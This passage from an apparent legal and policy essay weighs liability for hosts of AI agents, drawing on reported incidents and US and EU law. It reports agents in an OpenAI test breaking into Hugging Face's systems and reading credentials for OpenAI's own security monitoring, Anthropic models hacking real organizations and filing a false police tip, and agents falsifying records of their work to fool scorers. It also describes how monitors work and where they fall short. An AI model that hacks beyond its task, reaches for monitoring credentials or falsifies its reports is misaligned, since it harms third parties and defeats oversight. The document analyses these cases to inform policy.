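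Staff probably let the June test continue because signs of hacking looked normal in a hacking test. A compute provider that serves security companies has the same difficulty, since those companies' lawful work can look like an attack.

One team at OpenAI had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand its significance. A bar has this problem when a bartender starts a shift without hearing what the last one saw.

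Having little to lose by acting does not help much if nobody recognizes a sign as dangerous. Copyright hosts and owners of hacked websites often acted when they had little to lose. But OpenAI's staff let an internal test run, even though pausing it would not have lost the company any customers.

OpenAI now runs a monitor that reads the reasoning its models write out. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in writing. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew what to look for, and a monitor's value also depends on how many false alarms it raises.

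### One firm in almost every role

OpenAI had trained the models, ran them on its own systems, supplied the software around them and set the task, so it was the developer, inference provider, agent platform and operator. Venue-style liability would add little in such a case, because the firm that gave the agents their task is easy to find and can pay.

OpenAI probably also relied on an outside compute provider, since part of the test environment ran in a public cloud. That provider would have seen a large, well-known customer using a lot of processor time, as usual. Even if it had suspected something, it could hardly have cut off the whole company.

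The case is still relevant to other hosts. OpenAI could read its agents' instructions, outputs and reasoning, and had security staff on call, but it missed the attack while it was happening. A host that sees less of its customers' agents would need better luck or a clearer warning to catch a similar attack.

However, customers' agents may run under closer supervision than OpenAI's own experiments did. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the software and standing instructions from its coding product, and their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. OpenAI was testing its own products, but the results suggest that safeguards existed and that the company had deliberately left them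 out.

### Other hosts that the agents used

The agents also worked through outside companies not involved in the test. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted four accounts on four services. These companies resemble the third parties a venue-style rule would cover more than OpenAI does.

One was Modal, a compute provider. A Modal customer had put an application online that ran code for anyone, without requiring a login, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. In *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, Modal stresses that its own platform was not compromised and that such open access is never the default, but it does not mention whether it noticed the agents. The application was meant to run strangers' code, so the agents' activity might not have stood out even if Modal had looked.

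The open application was therefore the only warning sign before the attack. Modal's customer is more like the taxi company cited in *Rappaport*, which left the key in an unattended cab, than like a drunk patron. Modal is more like the owner of the garage where the cab was parked. A court would have to decide whether Modal should have checked for open applications.

At another company, which OpenAI does not name, the agents used a customer's account from July 9 to July 13 to store credentials and other material for the attack. The account belonged to a real user whose credentials had already leaked onto the internet, so an identity check would have pointed to the wrong person. A know-your-customer rule is more useful against people who sign up under false names than against agents that use an honest customer's account. To catch the agents, the host would have had to notice a change in how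 the account was being used.

Either company could have ended its own part in the attack by closing the account. This might have delayed the agents but would not have stopped them, because they were running on OpenAI's machines and had other accounts to try.

The victim, Hugging Face, was also a host, and it detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that sorts security alerts spotted the pattern. The company then used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It could not tell which model was behind the attack or who was running it, so it had no one to complain to. Only OpenAI could have stopped all the agents at once, but it did not know they needed to be stopped.

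The agents also moved quickly, going from a first foothold to administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours over a weekend (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. A host that waited until Monday morning to read complaints would be too late to stop an attack like this, even if it then acted at once.

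### Anthropic's agents on real websites

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that a wider search found a fourth case that the first had missed. It dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

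These models were connected to the real internet by a configuration error, not because they were trying to escape. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner.

In such a case, recognizing the danger would require combining information from two kinds of host. An inference provider that read the instructions and the model's reasoning would see an agent doing an authorized exercise. A compute provider would see traffic going to a real company, but not that the agent was treating the company as fictional.

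One of the models attacked the same company's website in four runs. If the runs happened one after another, a host that noticed the first attack could have prevented the other three. Venue-style liability is meant to address this pattern.

The false police tip differs because the harm was over almost as soon as it began. On July 18, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

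Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But the instructions did not rule out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This is an ordinary example of a gap in an agent's instructions causing a side effect.

A compute provider would have seen only a short message to a public website. An inference provider could have read the text but would have needed to understand that the page was real and that the model had witnessed nothing. A rule based on earlier warnings would not have applied to this first submission. Only a check before the model sent the form could have stopped it.

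Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the police department's spam filter caught the tip before any detective read it, so an inexpensive precaution by the victim prevented most of the harm. The police still criticized Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The delay did not make this tip more harmful, but if the agent had sent others during those two months, nobody would have stopped it.

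Anthropic's October disclosure also covered models that exploited flaws in outside servers and bypassed restrictions on data that its owners sell. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. Like Craigslist when it closed its personals section, Anthropic stopped a whole activity because it could not yet separate the harmful part from the rest. The shutdown mainly affected Anthropic's own research. A host that turned off live internet access for its customers would disable most of their agents.

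### What each kind of host can observe

Hosts differ greatly in what they can see. The table describes the usual arrangement, and individual products vary.

| Sign | Compute provider | Inference provider | Agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Account holder's | Account holder's | Account holder's |
| Processor use | Yes | For the model only | For the tools it runs |
| Network traffic | Destinations and volume, but rarely the contents | Requests to the model only | Yes, if it runs the agent's tools |
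| Prompts and outputs | Usually not | Yes | Usually |
| Results of an action | Rarely | Only what the agent's software sends back | Often |

The inference provider is best placed to learn what an agent is trying to do, because it handles the instructions and each proposed action. But it may not know whether a target is real or whether the customer has permission to test it. An agent platform that runs the tools can see both the proposed actions and their results. A compute provider mostly has to judge an agent from external evidence, such as billing records and network destinations.

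*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how compute providers could help governments oversee AI. It notes that providers already know who their customers are and how much processing they buy, and could report this without reading customers' code or data. The paper is mainly concerned with the training of very large models, which occupies thousands of processors for weeks and is hard to hide from the provider that bills for them.

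Processor use is a much poorer sign of a dangerous agent. If the model runs elsewhere, the agent needs only a small server to send requests and act on the replies. An agent that copies a clinic's records may use no more processing power than one that sends the clinic's appointment reminders. Traffic is more informative, since thousands of failed logins at one address look suspicious even if the provider cannot read the traffic itself.

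Encryption can now hide even more from hosts. Confidential computing keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it, so the provider's staff cannot read it. Nvidia, the main maker of AI processors, has built this into its data center chips since the H100. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want it. The provider can still see the bill and the traffic, and it can still refuse service by switching the machine off.

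Inference providers could give up their ability to read users' requests in the same way. Apple designed its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, so that Apple cannot read users' requests. An inference provider that did this would know little more than a compute provider, unless it ran an automatic monitor inside the encrypted system. Some hosts might adopt encryption to protect their customers, and others to avoid learning anything that could make them liable. Lichtman and Posner's suspicion of firms that give up control on purpose would apply to the second group, but a court might struggle to tell the two apart.

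Monitoring has improved over the same period. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Both systems cover the firms' internal work, so they do not show whether customers would tolerate such interruptions. A customer might switch hosts if its agents were stopped every time a monitor flagged a possible problem.

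Agents may also tamper with the records a host would check for signs of trouble, whereas a drunk customer usually can't change what a bartender remembers. METR found, though only in small tests, that agents had falsified what they had done in about 7% of the records it evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and that most were trying to fool the automatic scorer, but a falsified record misleads a human reader too. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that when the agents later attacked OpenAI's own systems, they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

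### Criminals, resellers and open models

Operators who intend harm have more reason than others to avoid hosts that monitor activity closely. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to commercial ones. These are two different ways to avoid scrutiny by the inference provider.

When access is resold, the provider still handles every request and can read it. But the account is in the reseller's name, and requests from many people may arrive mixed together. A bartender has a similar problem when a sober customer buys drinks for people the bartender can't see. If the provider closes the account, it cuts off the reseller's other customers, and the attacker can buy access from somebody else.

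An attacker using an open model downloads it and runs it himself, so no inference provider sees the prompts. If he rents the machine, the compute provider sees much less than an inference provider would. If he owns the machine, there is no host to hold liable. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many attackers have to rent machines for now, but smaller models can run on a single computer.

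Hugging Face's experience shows that honest users also have reasons to run open models on their own machines. When it tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. This also meant it did not have to send the stolen credentials to another company.

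The refusals were mistakes that came at a bad time for the victim of a break-in. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable open model ready before they need one, though it did not present the refusals as an argument against safeguards. If liability led inference providers to refuse more requests, more lawful customers would probably follow that advice. Providers would then no longer see some harmless and some harmful activity, and refusals would limit attackers less.

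Providers do catch some deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which groups abused the company's models. The report argues that AI helps attackers more by letting them work faster and against more targets at every stage than by inventing new attacks. This makes misuse harder for an inference provider to detect, because many stages, such as translating a message or sorting files, look harmless on their own.

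### Incidents without a denominator

Misuse reports like Anthropic's cover only the people whom the provider caught on models it runs, so they omit attackers who escaped detection or used an open model at home. A provider with better monitoring will also find more misuse, so it may look more dangerous than one that hardly checks. Similarly, if bars reported their own overservice, the most careful ones could have the worst records.

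Even where a firm says how much it searched, the incident rate depends on what it counts. Anthropic found three break-ins among 141,006 runs of hacking tests that it believed might have involved internet access, or about one in 47,000. It later searched a far broader set of 481 million records and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. Neither rate applies to customers' agents, which do different work with different safeguards.

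Outside investigators only partly solve the problem. OpenAI decided which questions and dates METR could examine, and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR's remit excluded the earlier warnings in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. METR's staff had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they considered often unreliable. They also acknowledged that wanting developers to keep inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their editorial choices. METR still stood by its conclusions, and reported that OpenAI had removed almost nothing important to them.

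This willingness matters because researchers can get much of the evidence only if the firm shares it. Drunk-driving researchers could use police records, which do not depend on what bars disclose. Without Hugging Face's public announcement, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what its agents had done, and Anthropic might not have searched for similar cases that month.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. To judge a rule for hosts, researchers would also need records of false alarms. If a host receives 1,000 alerts a month and one of them concerns a real attack, failing to act on that one looks much more excusable than if the host had received only three alerts.

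## Present law and proposals on liability for hosts

A host that ignores a warning about a customer's AI agent may owe the victim nothing under present US law. The clinic in the earlier example could sue the marketing firm that ran the agent, but the rental company that left its abuse reports unread would have several defences. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by such agents or how careful AI companies have to be. The debate so far has mostly been about developers and the users of their models, with little attention to hosts that are neither.

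### Negligence claims

To win a negligence claim, the clinic would have to show that the rental company owed it a duty of care. The company could cite the Gaithersburg case, in which Maryland's highest court found no duty because the restaurant did not control its patron. The clinic could answer that the company was able to switch the agent off. No US court appears to have decided this point for AI agents.

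The clinic may also be unable to recover its losses, because many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss without an injury or damage to property. The clinic has to notify its patients and repair its booking system, but nobody was physically hurt. Dram shop plaintiffs seldom face this obstacle, because crashes injure people. New Jersey law is again more favorable to plaintiffs than the law in most states. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), the state's Supreme Court let an airline sue over business it lost when a chemical fire at a rail yard forced it to evacuate its terminal.

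A claim that the host aided the wrongdoer would probably fail too. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that three social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies had known about the group's accounts for years and done too little to remove them. The Court held that this was not enough to make the companies accomplices.

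A host might also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Herbosch disputes the common assumption that AI's unpredictability rules out causation. The argument is especially weak once a host has received a detailed complaint describing what the agent is doing.

### Computer crime law and intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking. Some victims can sue under it, but it requires intent. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment with a confession if they had described employees. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into anything. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, said he would not look to the current statute for such a case.

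This leaves a gap in the law. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, without anybody being held responsible (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Victims also cannot use the statute to sue a developer for negligent software design.

Elimu Kajunju, another lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance, and that after several of them a further one is at least "knowing". This resembles the reasoning behind dram shop liability, but a bar is liable only for serving a customer whose drunkenness it could see, not for knowing that some customers get drunk. Similarly, a host that knows agents sometimes hack does not necessarily know that a particular customer's agent is hacking, though it does once somebody sends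 it the logs. Even then, the host has not itself entered the victim's system, so the statute fits it less well than it fits OpenAI.

### The open question of Section 230

Section 230 may block some claims that would otherwise succeed. It forbids courts to treat an internet service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The agent guessed the clinic's passwords and then posted patient records on a public page. If the rental company hosted that page, Section 230 would probably defeat a claim over the posting, because the claim would treat the company as the publisher. The company would find it harder to claim protection for the password guessing, which was a break-in rather than a publication.

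In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service covered by Section 230 keeps its protection even after it learns of harmful material, and most other courts have followed that decision. Venue-style liability would depend on that knowledge, so a state adopting it would have to define the host's wrong as continuing to run the agent, not as publishing what the agent wrote. A court might still treat the claim as one about publishing.

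Inference providers have a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than compute providers. The statute does not cover information that a service helped create, and an inference provider's machines generate every command the agent carries out. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a model's output counts as the provider's own information.

The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would change Section 230 and impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

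### The suits against OpenAI

On September 29, 2026, the New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit, brought under California's Unfair Competition Law, accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's anti-hacking law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter computer systems without authorization. LASST does not seek damages. OpenAI called the break-in a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit".

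The complaint relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. It is doubtful whether a compute provider "uses" an agent that its customer runs, and if it does not, AB 316 does not change its liability.

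Hugging Face is not a party, so LASST also has to show that it was itself harmed. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. Even if LASST wins, an order about future conduct will not establish what a victim of the July attack could recover.

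California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards and that the attack was a foreseeable result. A ruling that the attack was foreseeable could help later plaintiffs, including those who sue hosts. But neither suit tests the liability of an independent host, because OpenAI trained the models, ran them and set the task.

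### Contracts that move the risk

Hosts and developers also use contracts to decide who bears a loss. A typical cloud contract limits what the host owes the customer and requires the customer to indemnify (repay) the host if a third party sues it. If the limit were twelve months' fees, a customer paying $50 a month could recover at most $600, however badly an outage damaged its business.

Such terms do not bind the clinic, which did not sign them. It can sue the rental company for the full loss, and the company can try to recover the money from the marketing firm. If the firm can pay, the indemnity gives the rental company less reason to take care, much as insurance at a fixed premium does. If the firm cannot pay, the rental company bears the loss.

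Developers can shift risk in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objects that developers pass risk to smaller firms with little ability to test or repair the model. Its draft bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would void any clause requiring another firm to indemnify a developer of the most capable models. This ban would not stop a separate compute provider from demanding an indemnity from its own customers.

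### Europe

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes its producers strictly liable for defects. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court can presume the defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence. This helps victims who cannot see how a model works.

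The directive would not help the clinic, because only individuals can claim under it and neither financial loss alone nor a breach of privacy alone counts as damage. It also concerns defective products rather than careless service, so it mostly does not cover a compute provider that did not make or sell the agent. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI.

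The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to venue-style liability in its rule for hosts. A host is exempt from liability for illegal material or activity on its service that it does not know about. If a victim claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the host knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts promptly. A notice counts as knowledge if it is detailed enough for a diligent host to recognize the illegality without careful legal analysis. The law forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

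A host that read the clinic's complaint on Tuesday and did nothing until Thursday would probably lose this protection. That would not automatically make it liable, because the exemption only removes liability that national law would otherwise impose. The exemption covers "information" that customers store, so, like Section 230, it fits a page of stolen records better than a program that guesses passwords.

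### Who would pay under the proposals

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Under a national policy framework summarized by The Fulcrum, however, developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The two positions are compatible if developers are liable for agents that act against their operators' wishes but not for those working for thieves, though neither position addresses the host's liability.

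Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Before introducing it, Hawley spoke of liability for "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that the bill would hold a developer liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards, which is easier for victims to prove than recklessness.

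Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would go further by making developers liable even if they took reasonable care. Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as making it easier for third parties to sue. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

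The AI LEAD Act puts liability on the developer first. A deployer may also be liable if it modifies or misuses a system, but it can ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer is available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025)). Similarly, victims in dram shop cases tend to pursue the bar when the drinker cannot pay. Whether a host counts as a deployer would depend on how much of the agent it supplies.

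The Future of Life Institute's two model bills, published in July 2026, treat hosts in opposite ways. Under its product liability bill, anyone who makes a frontier model available to others in the course of business, "including by hosting", is a distributor. An inference provider running somebody else's model clearly fits this definition, but a compute provider may not if it only rents out a bare server on which the customer installs a model. If the model is defective, developers, distributors and deployers who helped cause the harm are jointly and severally liable.

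Suppose a defective model from a bankrupt developer causes $2 million of harm, and the court attributes 5% of that harm to the host. Even if it had no warning, the host could have to pay the whole $2 million rather than its $100,000 share, with nobody solvent to recover the rest from. But a host that ignored complaints about a thief for weeks would owe nothing under the bill if the thief's model had no defect.

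The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers only developers. It applies to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths within a year or more than $1 billion in property damage, so a leak of patient records would not qualify. It expressly exempts firms that host models or supply computing, unless they are affiliated with the developer or helped to shape the model. A large cloud company would be exempt when hosting a rival's model but not when hosting its own. The exemption does not affect other law, so a victim could still sue the host for negligence.

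In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, with the hosting provider and the user jointly and severally liable. US courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain dangerous however careful people are. Jurors would then not have to decide what reasonable care means in a new field. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for risks of physical harm, not data theft or financial loss.

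| Proposal | Who would pay | Trigger | Independent hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer and operator | Developer knew or should have known the agent could hack and lacked safeguards; the operator has a separate test | Not named |
| CLAIM Act draft | Developer | Harm by an agent, even with reasonable care | Not named |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | Unintended action against a third party | Not named |
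| AI LEAD Act | Developer, sometimes the deployer | Defect or failure to warn; a deployer's modification or misuse | Only as deployers |
| Trump America AI Act draft | Developer and deployer | Failure to prevent foreseeable harm | Only as deployers |
| Institute's product liability bill | Developer, distributor and deployer | Defective model | Liable as distributors |
| Institute's strict liability bill | Developer | Catastrophic harm | Exempt |
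| Porcaro | Host and user | Harm, even with reasonable care | Liable |

None of these proposals bases liability on continuing to serve a customer after warning signs. The Hawley–Murphy bill has a "should have known" test, but it concerns the agent's abilities, which a developer can learn before anyone runs the agent. Under dram shop law, by contrast, warning signs come from a particular customer.

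The institute's product liability bill has the most useful provisions. In deciding whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether the developer and the other firms involved monitored its behavior, had a channel for reports of harm, and investigated those reports promptly. Leaving an abuse address unread would count against them. But treating this as evidence of a defect is odd, because a developer could share liability for a "defect" that consisted partly of its host's failure to read abuse reports. A separate rule would make the host responsible for that failure.

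### Developer or host

One argument for concentrating liability on developers is that they choose the training data, the safety tests and the limits on what a model will do, while a host usually cannot repair a model it did not train. A developer's improvements can also protect people wherever the model runs, whereas a host can stop only the agents on its own machines. Few developers make the most capable models, so victims can easily find the developer.

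Developers also hold most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies. Strict liability removes the need to prove either. It also covers harm that occurs even when everyone has been careful. Because of such harm, Hawthorne questions in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework. Ohm urged senators to adopt strict liability for developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) also calls for changing the law so that AI companies are held responsible for how their systems behave.

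A developer may be unable to act once the agent is running. In the clinic example, the complaint went to the rental company, and the developer never saw it. If the agent used a downloaded model, the developer could not have switched it off even if the clinic had called. The institute's strict liability bill would make a developer that releases a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. That may make developers more cautious about releasing models, but it would not give anyone a way to stop copies already released.

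Developers who expect to pay damages could use their licences to require hosts to monitor agents. Lichtman and Posner describe this kind of bargain between the driver and the retailer, and it could work where a developer sells access through a few large inference providers. It is less likely to work with an open model, which anyone can download without negotiating. It also does not help if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction.

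Supporters of developer liability can answer that hosts know too little to deserve the blame. A compute provider may see only a customer's bill and some encrypted traffic, and strict liability for that customer would give it reason to turn away anything unfamiliar. This objection is strong against Porcaro's rule as applied to compute providers, but much weaker against a rule that makes them liable only after a specific warning, because the warning gives them the knowledge they lacked.

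Developers and hosts can both be liable. If a defective model breaks into the clinic on Monday night, the developer can be liable for that damage, and a host that ignores Tuesday's complaint can share liability for any further damage by Thursday. Developer liability makes host liability unnecessary only where the developer is also the host or can control the host by contract. This is the case in much of the market for the most capable closed models, but not for rented servers running open models.

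### Know-your-customer rules

Liability is of little use if nobody can identify the operator. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks modelled on banks' customer checks. Compute providers would verify customers who buy enough processing power to train the most advanced models, and would keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Smaller customers would be exempt, which keeps the cost down but leaves out almost everyone who runs an ordinary agent.

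The US Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 was broader in one respect, because it would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they bought, and to make foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. A provider could seek an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved program to detect and respond to signs of abuse. This exemption was a kind of safe harbour. It would have been more promising than the Texas training defence if officials checked how providers responded to abuse as well as their written procedures.

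The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reports on AI training. He kept the 2021 order he had signed at the end of his first term, which was behind the identity checks. In May 2025 the department took a narrower step under its export rules. It warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer based in China or certain other countries would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and listed warning signs.

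Under that guidance, a compute provider's duty depends on what it knows about a customer, as it would under venue-style liability. But the government enforces the guidance, which gives victims no compensation and covers training rather than agents that misbehave while running.

Identity checks would help the clinic find out whom to sue and the host find someone to warn. They would not have revealed that the marketing firm's agent was guessing passwords, since the firm was a real business with a valid address. They would also do little against an agent that takes over an honest customer's account, as OpenAI's agents did.

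### Insurers' exclusions

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from the policies that might pay such claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. It would apply to claims arising from almost any use, deployment or development of AI.

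In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Because the exclusions are optional, the requests show that insurers want to be able to refuse AI cover, but not how many customers have lost it. But other insurers have backed new AI cover, including policies that a startup called Armilla began selling in 2025 with the support of insurers at Lloyd's of London, which cover losses when AI tools perform badly.

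If a host's liability insurance excludes these claims, a cloud company with billions of dollars in assets would pay them itself, which would give it a strong reason to act on complaints. A small company renting out computing power would go bankrupt and leave the victim unpaid. Legislators could require hosts to carry insurance, but South Carolina's bars found that such a requirement does not make insurers offer affordable policies.

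## What the evidence predicts for hosts of AI agents

A venue-style rule would probably prevent a small share of the harm from AI agents, perhaps a few percent. Most of the benefit would come from stopping agents whose operators also want them stopped. The effect would vary by host, because a firm that only rents out machines sees much less of what an agent does than one that supplies the agent's model or tools.

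### Three hosts and six conditions

A compute provider that rents out a bare machine supplies only the hardware and the connection, and the customer installs all the software. The table applies the six conditions for success to this kind of provider and to the two kinds of host that know more about what an agent is doing.

| Condition | Compute provider renting bare machines | Inference provider | Agent platform |
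|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signs before the harm | Weak: mostly complaints and odd traffic | Good: every prompt and proposed action | Good: actions and often their results |
| Power to refuse | Mixed: can switch off the machine, but rarely one program | Good: can block a single request | Good: can pause one agent and withdraw its logins |
| Harm traceable to the host | Good: attacks come from its network addresses | Poor: victims cannot tell which model an agent used | Mixed: good if it runs the agent's tools |
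| Solvent defendant | Varies widely | Good for leading firms, poor for resellers | Varies: some are startups |
| Little displacement | Poor: one rented server is much like another | Mixed: another model can often take over | Mixed: the operator must set up tools and logins again |
| Mistakes cost little | Poor: a whole business may go offline | Mixed: one blocked request is minor, a closed account is not | Fair: one task has to wait |
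| **Verdict** | Suitable only after a specific complaint | Suitable if records solve the tracing problem | Most suitable, if it can pay |

Better sensors would not help compute providers much in telling harmful agents from harmless ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 processor. The readings distinguished between training a model, running a model and other computing with 97% accuracy. But an agent that guesses passwords and one that books appointments would both be classified as running a model.

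Some misuse, such as searching large amounts of code for security flaws, needs a lot of computing. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) concludes that such use may not be unusual enough for a cloud provider to spot. A compute provider therefore depends on complaints from people who have seen the harm.

Inference providers, by contrast, see the most but are the hardest for a victim to find. The clinic's records would contain the rented server's address, but nothing about which model chose the passwords. Hugging Face could not identify the model behind its break-in either. An inference provider has little reason to fear a lawsuit unless somebody can trace the server to the customer and the customer to the model.

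An agent platform can see an agent's actions and pause the agent without closing the whole account, and a victim can often find the platform. The main doubt is whether a startup could pay a large judgment.

### Why the 6.4% does not carry over

The 6.4% fall in alcohol-related road deaths depends on where people drink. *Epidemiology and Consequences of Drinking and Driving* describes a 1999 telephone survey of 5,733 people in which 54% of drinking-and-driving trips began at bars, taverns or restaurants.

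Many combinations of facts could produce a 6.4% fall. Suppose those trips also caused 54% of deaths, half of the dangerous drivers had looked drunk, the law made bars refuse 30% of those, and 80% of the people refused did not then drink elsewhere and drive. The reduction would be 54% × 50% × 30% × 80%, or about 6.5%. Nobody has measured the last three figures for bars, and all four would be different for AI hosts.

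Some differences between drinkers and agents suggest that liability would reduce harm from agents less. A drinker who moves from the bar to his home seldom drives afterwards, but an agent that moves to another host is just as dangerous. Agents can also do harm faster than drinkers. A bar may have an evening to notice a customer's condition, but OpenAI's agents took control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines in under 13 hours.

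Another difference suggests that liability would have a larger effect on hosts than on bars. Bar staff often served even actors who seemed obviously drunk, and refusing a customer can mean losing a tip or facing anger. Software can pause an agent without putting an employee in that position.

Harm from AI agents may also be concentrated in a few incidents. Road deaths come from thousands of separate crashes, so preventing 6% of the crashes prevents about 6% of the deaths. If a single agent incident caused half of a year's damage, the rule's effect that year would depend mainly on whether a host stopped it.

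### A rough estimate

A simple formula makes the assumptions explicit:

share of harm prevented = H × S × R × N

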